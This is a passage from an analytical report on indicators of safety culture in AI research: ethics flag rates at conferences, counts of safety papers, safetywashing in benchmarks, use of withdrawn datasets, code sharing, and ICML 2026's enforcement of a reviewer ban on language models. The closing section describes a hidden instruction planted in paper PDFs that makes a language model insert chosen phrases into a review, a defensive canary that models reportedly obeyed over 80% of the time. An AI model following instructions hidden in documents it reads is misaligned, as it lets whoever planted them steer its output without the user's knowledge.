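| Both | 500 (4.6%) | 474 (4.4%) | 502 (3.8%) |

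The percentages in the first column use the 2023 report's count of submissions. By the 2022 report's count, the number of flagged papers in the datasets track rose by about a third instead of falling slightly. The rate fell by either count, but by much less if the earlier one is right. Neither report explains why the counts differ. The later figure of 112 equals the 81 flagged papers plus the 31 with confirmed issues, so somebody may have counted those 31 twice, but this is only a guess.

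The form also changed. In 2023 reviewers who flagged a main-track paper had to name at least one area of concern, which had been optional in 2022. This probably deterred some casual flags. Without the 115 flags that named no area, the main track's 2022 rate would be 2.9%, and the 3.2% in 2023 would be an increase. That comparison overcorrects, because some of those reviewers would have named an area if the form had required it. Still, the new form alone could explain the main track's fall, which is also small enough, on the 2023 report's own figures, to be due to chance.

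The drop in the datasets track's rate is too large to be chance, but a track that more than doubles in size may attract different papers. For example, a set of mathematics problems raises fewer questions about consent than a collection of photographs of people. Crediting authors with the drop would require comparing similar papers from the two years.

The breakdown by area also fits poorly with the chairs' conclusion. They noted that reviewers had flagged discrimination, bias and fairness at nearly triple the previous year's rate. If fewer flags mean that researchers care more, this increase should mean that they had become much more careless about bias. The form again explains part of the increase. In the 2022 figures, reviewers named no area for 80 of the 362 flags and answered "I don't know" for another 38, so the count for every specific area was bound to rise once they had to choose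 one.

The report appears to have calculated the 2023 percentages in that breakdown from the 2022 total. Reviewers flagged 122 main-track papers for bias in 2023, which the report gives as 33.7%, but 122 is 33.7% of the 362 papers flagged in 2022 and 30.9% of the 395 flagged in 2023. The other seven percentages for 2023 also match division by 362. Privacy and security, for example, should be 23.0% instead of 25.1%. With the right total, the share of flags that mentioned bias was about 2.4 times the previous year's. The mistake doesn't reverse any trend, but along with the conflicting counts it suggests that nobody was maintaining these figures as a consistent series.

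### Flags at other conferences

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes all its submissions and reviews, so outsiders can count its ethics flags. Nishi and colleagues found that flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The conference also grew a great deal, so the rate rose by less than the count. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of the 47,893 submissions in their full collection, or 5.2%. The true rate is somewhat higher, because the collection includes submissions from 2021, when flags were not public.

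Few flags lead to a close examination. According to ICLR's account of its 2023 process, the program chairs went through 190 flagged papers, and the ethics committee reviewed at least 20 in detail. Five got conditional acceptances. The organisers gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. This is an efficient way to protect the conference's reputation, but a harmful project with weak results may get no ethical advice.

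At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, reviewers or area chairs flagged 45 of 812 submissions, or 5.5% (FAccT, 2025), which is higher than the rate at NeurIPS in 2023. FAccT researchers specialise in the ethics of computing, so the higher rate is probably due to more research on people and reviewers who know what to look for, rather than to carelessness about ethics. The most common reason for a flag was that a study of human subjects did not mention review by an ethics committee. Authors who had obtained approval could have avoided such a flag by adding one sentence.

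False alarms seem even more common at the language technology conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain that a huge majority of flagged papers came without a justification. Some reviewers flagged a paper and then wrote "No ethical concerns" in the space for explaining why. Others thought that any paper that used human annotators or was about ethics needed an ethics review.

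ACL also publishes more about what happens after a paper is flagged. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review. About 20 of those were withdrawn or rejected early. The ethics reviews found no issue in one paper, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four. Only some of these papers were then submitted to the main ACL conference. It accepted 12 of the 19 with minor issues and three of the seven with major ones, and did not accept the one paper that had been recommended for rejection. The numbers are small, and the report is slightly inconsistent (it later refers to 26 papers with serious issues). But unlike NeurIPS's figures for 2023, they show how many flags were upheld and suggest that papers with more severe issues were less likely to be accepted.

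### Repairing the indicator

The most useful addition would be a random audit of unflagged papers, like hospital audits of patient records. Ethics reviewers should read these papers mixed with flagged ones, without knowing which are which. If 10% of unflagged papers had a problem, a sample of 250 would give an estimate between roughly 6% and 14%. At two reviews per paper, the audit would add about 500 ethics reviews, about half the number NeurIPS needed for its 502 flagged papers in 2023. That year 396 people volunteered, so the extra work looks manageable.

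Repeating the duplicate-committee experiment would show whether training had made flagging more reliable. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process most years, and could record the flags again in a second round.

The categories also need to stay the same. NeurIPS listed seven areas in 2021, added its new code of ethics as an eighth in 2023, and gave ethics reviewers a rather different list in 2024, which included environmental impact and deception. Together, these changes make it hard to follow any one concern over time, even if each was sensible. When organisers want to improve the form, they could give the old version to a random half of reviewers for one year and measure how much the new wording changes the flag rate. Keeping plagiarism and fraud out of the total would also help. ICML's *Research Ethics* includes them among its flag categories but sends those cases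 straight to the program chairs.

Without naming any paper, a conference can report how many flags its ethics reviewers upheld, how serious the problems were and what the authors changed. Authors have to do more to score well on changes than to avoid a flag, because a change may mean collecting new consent or rerunning an experiment.

Conferences rarely learn what happens to a project after they reject it. Nishi and colleagues found 370 resubmitted ICLR papers with no relevant change to the research. Of these, 217 showed no visible response to the ethical concern, and the other 153 changed mainly how they discussed it. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of flags. Nishi and colleagues propose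 requiring authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier flag and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. That conference could then check the answers against the paper and publish the share of authors who had fixed the problem.

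## Counting safety papers and their citations

Another way to gauge researchers' interest in safety is to count the papers they publish about it. Safety papers would be harder to fake in large numbers than impact statements, because a paper takes months of work, while an author can paste in an impact statement in a minute.

A count of safety papers measures what researchers choose to study, which is at best loosely related to safety culture. People can study a risk without being careful themselves. A hospital may publish a lot of research on infections and still employ doctors who don't wash their hands. An AI team that delays a release to run one more test shows caution, but it may never write a paper about the delay. The count also depends heavily on how a safety paper is defined.

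### Three counts

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, is the count with the widest scope. It estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with minimal harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. This includes explainability, bias and robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), but not most research on privacy or public policy. Staff labelled a sample of articles, and ETO then chose simple rules, many of them keywords, that predicted these labels. Each rule had to be right about at least 74% of the articles it picked out. ETO used the rules to label many more articles and trained a classifier on the result.

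A 2026 classification covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety of advanced AI systems, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted papers from ten conferences, including three on ethics and three on language technology, into very similar classes. They define safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. (Aligning a system means getting it to pursue the goals people intend.) A language model first kept any paper that might qualify, then in a second pass removed those in which safety was only a side note, which cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

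| | ETO | Three conferences | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | All AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | 55,794 accepted papers, 2019–2026 | 69,290 accepted papers, 2020–2025 |
| Definition of safety | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
| Safety papers | About 45,000 | 2,328 | 2,182 |
| Share over the whole period | About 2% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Change in share | Not given | 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 | 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 |

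ETO uses the broadest definition of a safety paper but reports the lowest share. One reason is that its data end in 2023, just before the fastest growth. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers made up 1.5% of the total in 2023 and 4.0% in 2024. ETO also measures safety papers as a share of AI articles published anywhere, many of which presumably apply an existing method to a new problem and have little reason to discuss safety.

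The two conference counts mostly agree, but they are not independent. Their classes have nearly the same names, they cover many of the same papers, and both were made with DeepSeek language models. Their agreement mainly suggests that a language model can apply this definition fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the definition is good.

Silva and Oduro also tested consistency by using a language model from a different family. The two models agreed closely on which papers to keep in the first pass, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.89. They agreed only moderately on whether a paper's concern with safety or ethics was central enough to count, with a kappa of 0.46, though this is well above the 0.11 for ethics flags at NeurIPS.

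Looser methods give much larger numbers. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, about a fifth of all papers on language models. That is more safety papers than ETO found across all AI research in six years. The total may include many papers that only mention safety. Chu and colleagues' search for papers on hallucination (language models making things up) returned about 37,100 results, most of which mentioned it only as background.

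### What the label covers

Two topics account for 1,114 of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count, or 48%. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has 657 papers, and alignment training, which teaches models to behave as people want, has 457. Without these two topics, safety's share of all accepted papers would fall from 4.2% to 2.2%.

| Topic | Three conferences | Silva and Oduro |
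|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Control researchers look for ways to stop an AI system from causing harm even if the system is trying to. Their work is directly relevant to the catastrophes that many safety researchers fear, but it hardly appears in either count. Both counts leave out preprints and blog posts, so they may miss control research published in those forms.

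Adversarial robustness (resisting deliberately misleading inputs) and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) together make up about 25% of the papers in both counts. The two classifications split that 25% between the topics very differently, so a trend in either topic alone would be hard to trust.

Some of the growth also comes from the definition of safety research. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper about fooling an image classifier with altered pictures is reliability research, but a paper about fooling a language model is safety research. Many researchers have moved from image classifiers to language models since 2020, so similar work is now counted as safety research. Tracking the safety and reliability classes together would show how much of the growth comes from this shift.

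The number of safety papers can change severalfold depending on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also sorted conference papers into safety and ethics, but they counted robustness and similar work as safety. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers, but Silva and Oduro had classed only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two classifications matched for 81% of the ethics papers.

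### Has the concern spread, or only the label?

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation, research programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but the share across all years before 2026 was about a third, so the share has probably fallen. The size of the fall is less certain because it depends on a hand-picked list that may leave out newer organisations.

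The number of papers linked to established safety groups grew thirtyfold. But the number without a known link grew from four to about 800, so most of the growth came from researchers outside those groups.

One interpretation is that concern about safety has spread. These researchers could have worked on something else, and apparently no funder whose mission is safety paid them to work on it. A change in the field's culture would probably produce this pattern.

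The other is that safety has become a convenient label for popular research. Anyone can now test a chatbot, and a new way to trick one is publishable. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it a better product as well as a safer one. A researcher could do either kind of work without worrying much about harm.

Silva and Oduro found 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, a jump that came soon after ChatGPT made language models the most popular subject in the field. The timing suggests that much of the growth reflects a change in research topics, since habits and assumptions seldom change that fast.

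About 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and this share was almost the same in 2020–22 as in 2023–25. It would probably have fallen if newcomers cared much less about harm than earlier researchers did, and risen if concern were deepening. But abstracts are short, and a researcher may worry about a harm without mentioning it there, so we can't tell from abstracts alone whether concern has changed.

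It would help to track how people new to safety research do the rest of their work. If they test their other models more thoroughly or release them more cautiously after publishing a safety paper, the growth in safety papers would be good evidence of a change in culture.

### Safetywashing

Some research counted as safety work may do little more than make AI systems more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress on safety. They investigated how easily this could happen with safety benchmarks.

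The researchers first scored 26 chat models on general capability. They took the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and calculated a weighted average. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

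| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Doesn't fill gaps in a story with stereotypes | −0.37 |
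| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so by this measure the first four benchmarks look much like capability tests. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce that the model had become more truthful, which might be accurate even if the company had done nothing specifically for safety. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a company would be less likely to improve its score on that test by accident.

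Ren and colleagues cite the example of BBQ, a test of bias. It includes a set of easier questions, mainly for comparison, that a model can answer correctly from the text alone. Scores on these questions correlated with capability at 0.77, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

A result can depend more on the choice of metric than on the property being measured. Calibration is one example. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they predict a 70% chance of rain. One common measure of language models' calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 0.20.

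*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the researchers summarising the study, reported that about half of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. A reader objected that more capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers may have had better safety methods, so the correlation could partly reflect successful safety work. The reader also pointed out that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with strong safety training. One of the researchers accepted that the correlations don't show cause and effect and might not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that larger models won't solve.

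That defence seems reasonable. A high correlation is a reason to ask what a safety team added, but it doesn't prove that the team added nothing. As Ren and colleagues note, a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

### Later work on safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only for kinds of failure specified in advance, and 79% relied mainly on a pass or fail rate, which treats a rude reply and instructions for a weapon as equal failures. Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to people.

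Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. For one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

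F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1. Its precision is 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The link with capability again depended on the metric. F1 correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16, down from 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested nine models instead of 20. Ren and colleagues had a larger sample of 26 models, but several came from the same families and all are now old. Their exact figures probably don't apply to current models.

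These studies examine benchmarks, not papers, so they don't show what share of safety papers is safetywashing. But the problem could affect many papers, because 94% of those in Silva and Oduro's count use automated measurements. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Counting how many do so would be more informative than counting benchmarks, since creators might prefer not to mention a high correlation that makes their benchmark less impressive.

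### What citations add

According to ETO, the average AI safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. This suggests that safety papers have readers outside a small group. If they didn't, we could learn little about the wider field from counting them.

A few famous papers have a large effect on average citation counts. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, safety articles with an American author averaged 48 citations. The most cited 14% averaged 235, so they received about two thirds of the total. The other articles averaged about 18.

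Citation counts also depend on an article's age. Articles with an Indian author averaged only 13 citations, but India's yearly output grew by 1,481% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States. Most of the Indian articles are therefore recent, and other researchers have had little time to cite them.

A single missing paper can distort the total for a whole company. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five large AI companies and six American universities. The companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. The data left out an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's total without it was 17,709. The citation count also doesn't distinguish between the people who presumably cite that paper out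 of concern for safety and those who just want a more useful chatbot.

It would be interesting to know whether researchers who don't work on safety cite those who do. Roytburg and Miller considered using citations to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, but thought them a noisy sign of intellectual influence, so they looked at who writes papers together instead. Among 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, 83% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides.

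The divide may be less sharp than these figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and authors by keywords, and 51% of the authors in their network had used terms from both fields. They also left out the 78% of authors who had only one paper. Still, collaborations within each side were much more common than expected by chance, which fits Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that papers from the two fields seldom engage with each other.

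A citation also doesn't show that anyone used the work. Researchers often cite a benchmark when surveying earlier research without running it. Chu and colleagues studied 31 benchmarks for language model safety and found that, among those with public code, only 39% ran without modification. Citation rates were not clearly related to code quality, but were higher for benchmarks with prominent authors.

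Benchmarks whose code ran as supplied had significantly more citations. Working code matters mainly to people who try to run it, so some of the citations probably reflect use. To estimate how many, someone could read a random sample of the citing papers and check whether they report results on the benchmark. That would take a few days and give much better evidence of use than the citation total.

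### The safety share of company research

A company's publications might show how much of its research effort goes into safety. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to measure this using 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. A language model estimated from each title how likely the publication was to be about safety.

The share of Anthropic's posts about safety fell over time, which surprised Finke because the company has a reputation for putting safety first. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. The estimates were imprecise, and the three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

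One reader soon pointed out that Finke had not included Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research. Another objected that leading AI companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build more capable models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of work in other sciences, which lowers its safety share for reasons unrelated to how it builds chatbots.

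The second objection is the most serious, because a company can raise its apparent safety share just by becoming more secretive. The numbers here are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety projects | 20, of which it publishes 15 | 20, of which it publishes 15 |
| Capability projects | 80, of which it publishes 30 | 80, of which it publishes 5 |
| Safety's share of its projects | 20% | 20% |
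| Safety's share of its publications | 33% | 75% |

The company's research hasn't changed, but its publications now seem to be mostly about safety. Conversely, Finke suggests that Anthropic's safety share may have fallen because the people who build its products began publishing more. Finke also acknowledges that counting every publication equally is a major weakness, since a blog post may describe a week's work or a year's.

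Strauss and colleagues' data have the same problem. Safety and reliability papers made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. Companies may care more about safety, or they may keep more of their other research private. Strauss and colleagues also found signs that companies and universities both published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

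The topics companies leave out of their safety research may be more informative than the research's total share. Only 4% of their papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% at universities. Companies have the best data on how people use their products, so they could study these areas more easily than anyone else. They may be doing so privately, but then the public and other researchers don't learn from the work.

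Outsiders can't correct these shares without knowing how much research each company keeps private. The share of staff or computing power a company devotes to safety would not depend on what it publishes, but outsiders can seldom check those figures either.

### Whose harms count

Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They argue that a definition of safety also determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias. Of their 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities, compared with 77 papers in ethics research that did.

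Part of this result follows from their definition, because their rules usually classify research on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this, but argue that the class labels do not affect how often safety papers mention race. That isn't quite right, because a paper on racial bias in language models would normally have been classified as ethics and so left out of the safety total.

Their evidence on vocabulary avoids this problem. They found 254 papers on race across both classes, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others were about safety methods. For example, researchers found that systems for detecting or removing toxic language harmed speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. It also seems like a safety problem by any ordinary definition, because the systems harmed some of the people they should protect.

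ETO's broad definition, which includes bias, would count more of this work. But a broad definition makes the total harder to interpret. The total can double because more people study racial bias, how to contain a dangerous system, or how to make image classifiers slightly more reliable.

Silva and Oduro therefore chose a narrow definition even though they criticise it. It matches the risks emphasised in AI companies' own safety frameworks and keeps ordinary improvements in reliability out of the total. It also exposed a second gap, since only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. People worried about catastrophes and people worried about discrimination both have reason to be dissatisfied with that research, but the rising total alone would not have shown why.

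Ren and colleagues also want a narrower definition, but theirs would reserve "safety" for research goals that are measurably distinct from general capability. Most of the bias benchmarks they tested would meet that standard, while the tests of how well models satisfy people's preferences would not. Their approach could restore much of the bias research that Silva and Oduro's definition excludes, and remove some of the alignment training that makes up a large part of both conference counts.

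No single total can fit all these definitions. Counts by topic would be more useful, as long as researchers keep the categories the same from year to year and publish the label for each paper. Readers could then add up the counts for the topics they consider safety.

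## Observed conduct: retired datasets, shared code and reviewers' promises

Counts of papers don't measure how researchers behave while they work, but some of that behaviour can be observed. Authors name the datasets they used and link to their code, and in 2026 the ICML organisers tested whether reviewers were keeping a promise.

These traces reflect research norms related to safety, such as respecting other people's consent, letting others check a result, and following a rule when nobody seems to be watching. They don't measure safety itself, since a laboratory could do well on all of them and still release a dangerous model.

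### Datasets that their creators withdrew

In 2019 two popular image datasets of people were taken down from their official websites. Researchers at Duke University had made DukeMTMC from video of people on campus, and an internal investigation found that the researchers had broken the rules on research with human subjects. Microsoft had made MS-Celeb-1M from about ten million photographs of 100,000 people, which it took from the internet without asking anyone, and some of the supposed celebrities were private individuals.

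Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, sampled a fifth of the papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or a dataset derived from either, and checked which had actually used the data. Among papers published in 2020, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M, which scale up to about 370 and 275 across all the citing papers. The true numbers are probably higher, because they couldn't find every derived dataset. Some of the researchers, though, may have started their projects before the datasets were withdrawn.

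Most of the continued use involved derived datasets, which are not removed when the original is withdrawn. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers counted at least 135 papers that had used the Duke data after its withdrawal, at least 116 of them through a derived dataset. The best known, DukeMTMC-ReID, contains cropped pictures for training programs to recognise the same person on different cameras.

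This indicator is useful because stopping puts the researcher at a disadvantage. Earlier methods have published scores on the old datasets, so an author who avoids those datasets can't easily show that a new method is better. *About Datasets*, a help page for authors and referees, acknowledges this. Under its rules, authors should generally not use withdrawn datasets and must justify any exception in detail, and referees may not demand a comparison on one.

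Counting also takes fairly little work. By searching for dataset names in 2021, the NeurIPS organisers found papers that reviewers had missed, and Bengio and colleagues recommended automating such searches and running them early in the review process. A program checks every paper against the same list, so it avoids much of the inconsistency that affects reviewers' flags.

Somebody still has to read the papers that the search finds, because an author may name a dataset only to discuss it. In the sample that Peng and colleagues read, 65% of the papers citing MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives had used them, but only 41% of those citing DukeMTMC or its derivatives had done so. Even with careful reading, Peng and colleagues could not tell which dataset an author meant in 42 of the 446 cases in a wider check of dataset citations.

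### Ignorance or disregard?

A researcher who uses a withdrawn dataset may not know that it was withdrawn. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) examined six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or partly removed. Only the creators of Tiny Images publicly asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M disappeared from their websites, and Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over".

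So the 2020 figures partly measure how badly the creators communicated. Comparing datasets could help separate ignorance from disregard. If the use of Tiny Images fell much faster than the use of DukeMTMC, most researchers were probably willing to stop once somebody asked them. The comparison would need to account for changes in popularity, since researchers also abandon datasets that have become too easy.

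There appears to be no newer count across the field. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports four code projects on GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the study by Peng and colleagues. But the two teams searched in different ways, and both counted code projects rather than papers, so the drop may not be real.

Individual papers show that the practice has continued. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes DukeMTMC as one of the two most widely used datasets in the work it covers. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) uses six test datasets, three of which come from the Duke recordings. Projects already under way in 2019 are unlikely to explain this.

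Ignorance can't explain every case either. *How Private is Private?* (2026), on methods for hiding people's identity in photographs, uses MegaFace and a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M. The paper acknowledges that nobody in the pictures gave individual consent and that the collection of MS-Celeb-1M "has drawn community scrutiny". The researchers released lists of file names instead of the pictures, so that users would get the pictures from the original providers. However, Luccioni and colleagues record that MegaFace's creators had stopped distributing it years earlier. The research may well help protect privacy, but a simple count would treat it the same as a paper on surveillance.

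If a conference began to punish the use of withdrawn datasets, authors could hide some of that use. They would still have to name the datasets they tested on, because their scores would otherwise be useless for comparison. But they could start from a model that somebody else had trained on the withdrawn pictures and mention only the model.

### Sharing code and data

Other researchers can check an experiment much more easily if they have the code and the data. Preparing code for strangers takes time and may expose mistakes.

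*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often papers at five large conferences included details that help others repeat the work, and how this changed between 2014 and 2024. The researchers gave a language model the text of all 56,800 published papers and set aside the theoretical ones, which left 52,328. The model checked each of these for seven details: a link to code, public data, how the data was divided for training and testing, pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings. It had to support each answer with a quotation. The researchers developed their instructions on 400 papers that people had already classified, and afterwards checked a random 160 papers themselves.

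| Share of experimental papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A link to code | 13% | 69% |
| Public data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven details | 8% | 43% |

This change is so large that errors by the language model could hardly have produced it. It is less certain how much researchers' conduct changed, because the model checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to code. A link to an empty web page would count the same as a link to a complete, working program. In an older study that Coakley and colleagues cite, researchers managed to run the code for only 48% of 601 computer science papers.

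Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They took the success rates from an earlier study, in which researchers reproduced 86% of papers with both code and data and 33% of papers with data only. For 2024 the calculation is roughly

64% × 0.86 + 27% × 0.33 = 64%

where 27% is the share of papers with public data but no code. Papers without public data count as zero. The success rates come from just 22 papers, six successes out of seven and five out of 15. With numbers that small, the true rate for papers with both code and data could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain, and the simple counts in the table are much better evidence.

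More code sharing is probably a good sign for safety in most of machine learning, but it may be a bad sign in research on attacks. A researcher who finds a reliable way to make chatbots give dangerous instructions may be right to keep the code private.

### Did checklists cause the improvement?

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR began inviting an optional statement in 2022. Authors shared much more in 2024 than in 2018, but that alone doesn't show that these requirements caused the improvement.

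But the share of NeurIPS papers with a link to code rose by about 5 percentage points a year both before and after the checklist was introduced. At that rate, it would have risen by about 25 points in five years even without the checklist. Someone who only compared the years before and after would attribute that whole increase to the checklist.

Coakley and colleagues therefore compared the rates of change before and after the checklist for seven details at five conferences. Improvement sped up in 15 of the 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 17 or 18 we would expect by chance.

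That is not evidence that checklists worked, nor is it strong evidence that they failed. ICML had only two years of papers after its checklist, too few for a meaningful trend. The use of public data had reached 91% by 2024, so it could not have kept rising at its earlier rate whatever the conferences did. A checklist could also have caused a sudden jump, which may not show up in a comparison of slopes.

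The figures for NeurIPS, which has had its checklist longest, suggest a more specific effect.

| Detail in NeurIPS papers | Change per year before the checklist, in percentage points | Change per year after |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Experimental settings | −0.8 | 3.1 |
| Division of the data | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Software versions | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Pseudocode | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Link to code | 5.0 | 4.9 |
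| Public data | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Authors can add any of the five details that improved faster by writing a little more. The other two require them to release something or choose different data. Five out of seven could easily be luck, and the use of public data was running out of room to grow. But the steep rise in naming the hardware, which takes one sentence, is hard to dismiss, and hardware was the only detail whose reporting sped up at all five conferences.

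A stronger comparison would include a conference that had no checklist in the same years. If code sharing rose by 12 points at a conference with a new checklist and by 10 at a similar one without, the checklist's estimated effect would be two points instead of 12. This comparison would still be imperfect, because many researchers submit to several conferences and may carry habits from one to another, and some may choose a conference for its rules.

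Random assignment deals with the second problem. In 2026, ICML randomly assigned some reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help from them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that the detector Pangram classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the looser policy. Both groups were reviewing for the same conference in the same weeks, so a general rise in the use of language models can't explain the gap. The ban apparently changed what reviewers did, though clearly not all of them obeyed it.

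### Hidden marks at ICML

ICML let reviewers say which policy they preferred, and did not apply the ban to anyone who preferred the looser one. Many reviewers had a personal stake in behaving well. Every paper's authors had to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) had warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their own papers rejected.

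The organisers then tested whether reviewers under the ban had kept to it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the test worked:

1. The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF file, invisible to a human reader, which told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
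3. They searched the reviews for each paper's two phrases, and a person checked every match.

A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would usually submit both phrases without noticing. In trials shortly before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A reviewer who wrote unaided would almost never use both phrases, because the chance of any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review, among all those under the ban, at 1 in 10,000. This is much stricter than a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 for each review, which could produce several false accusations at a conference this size.

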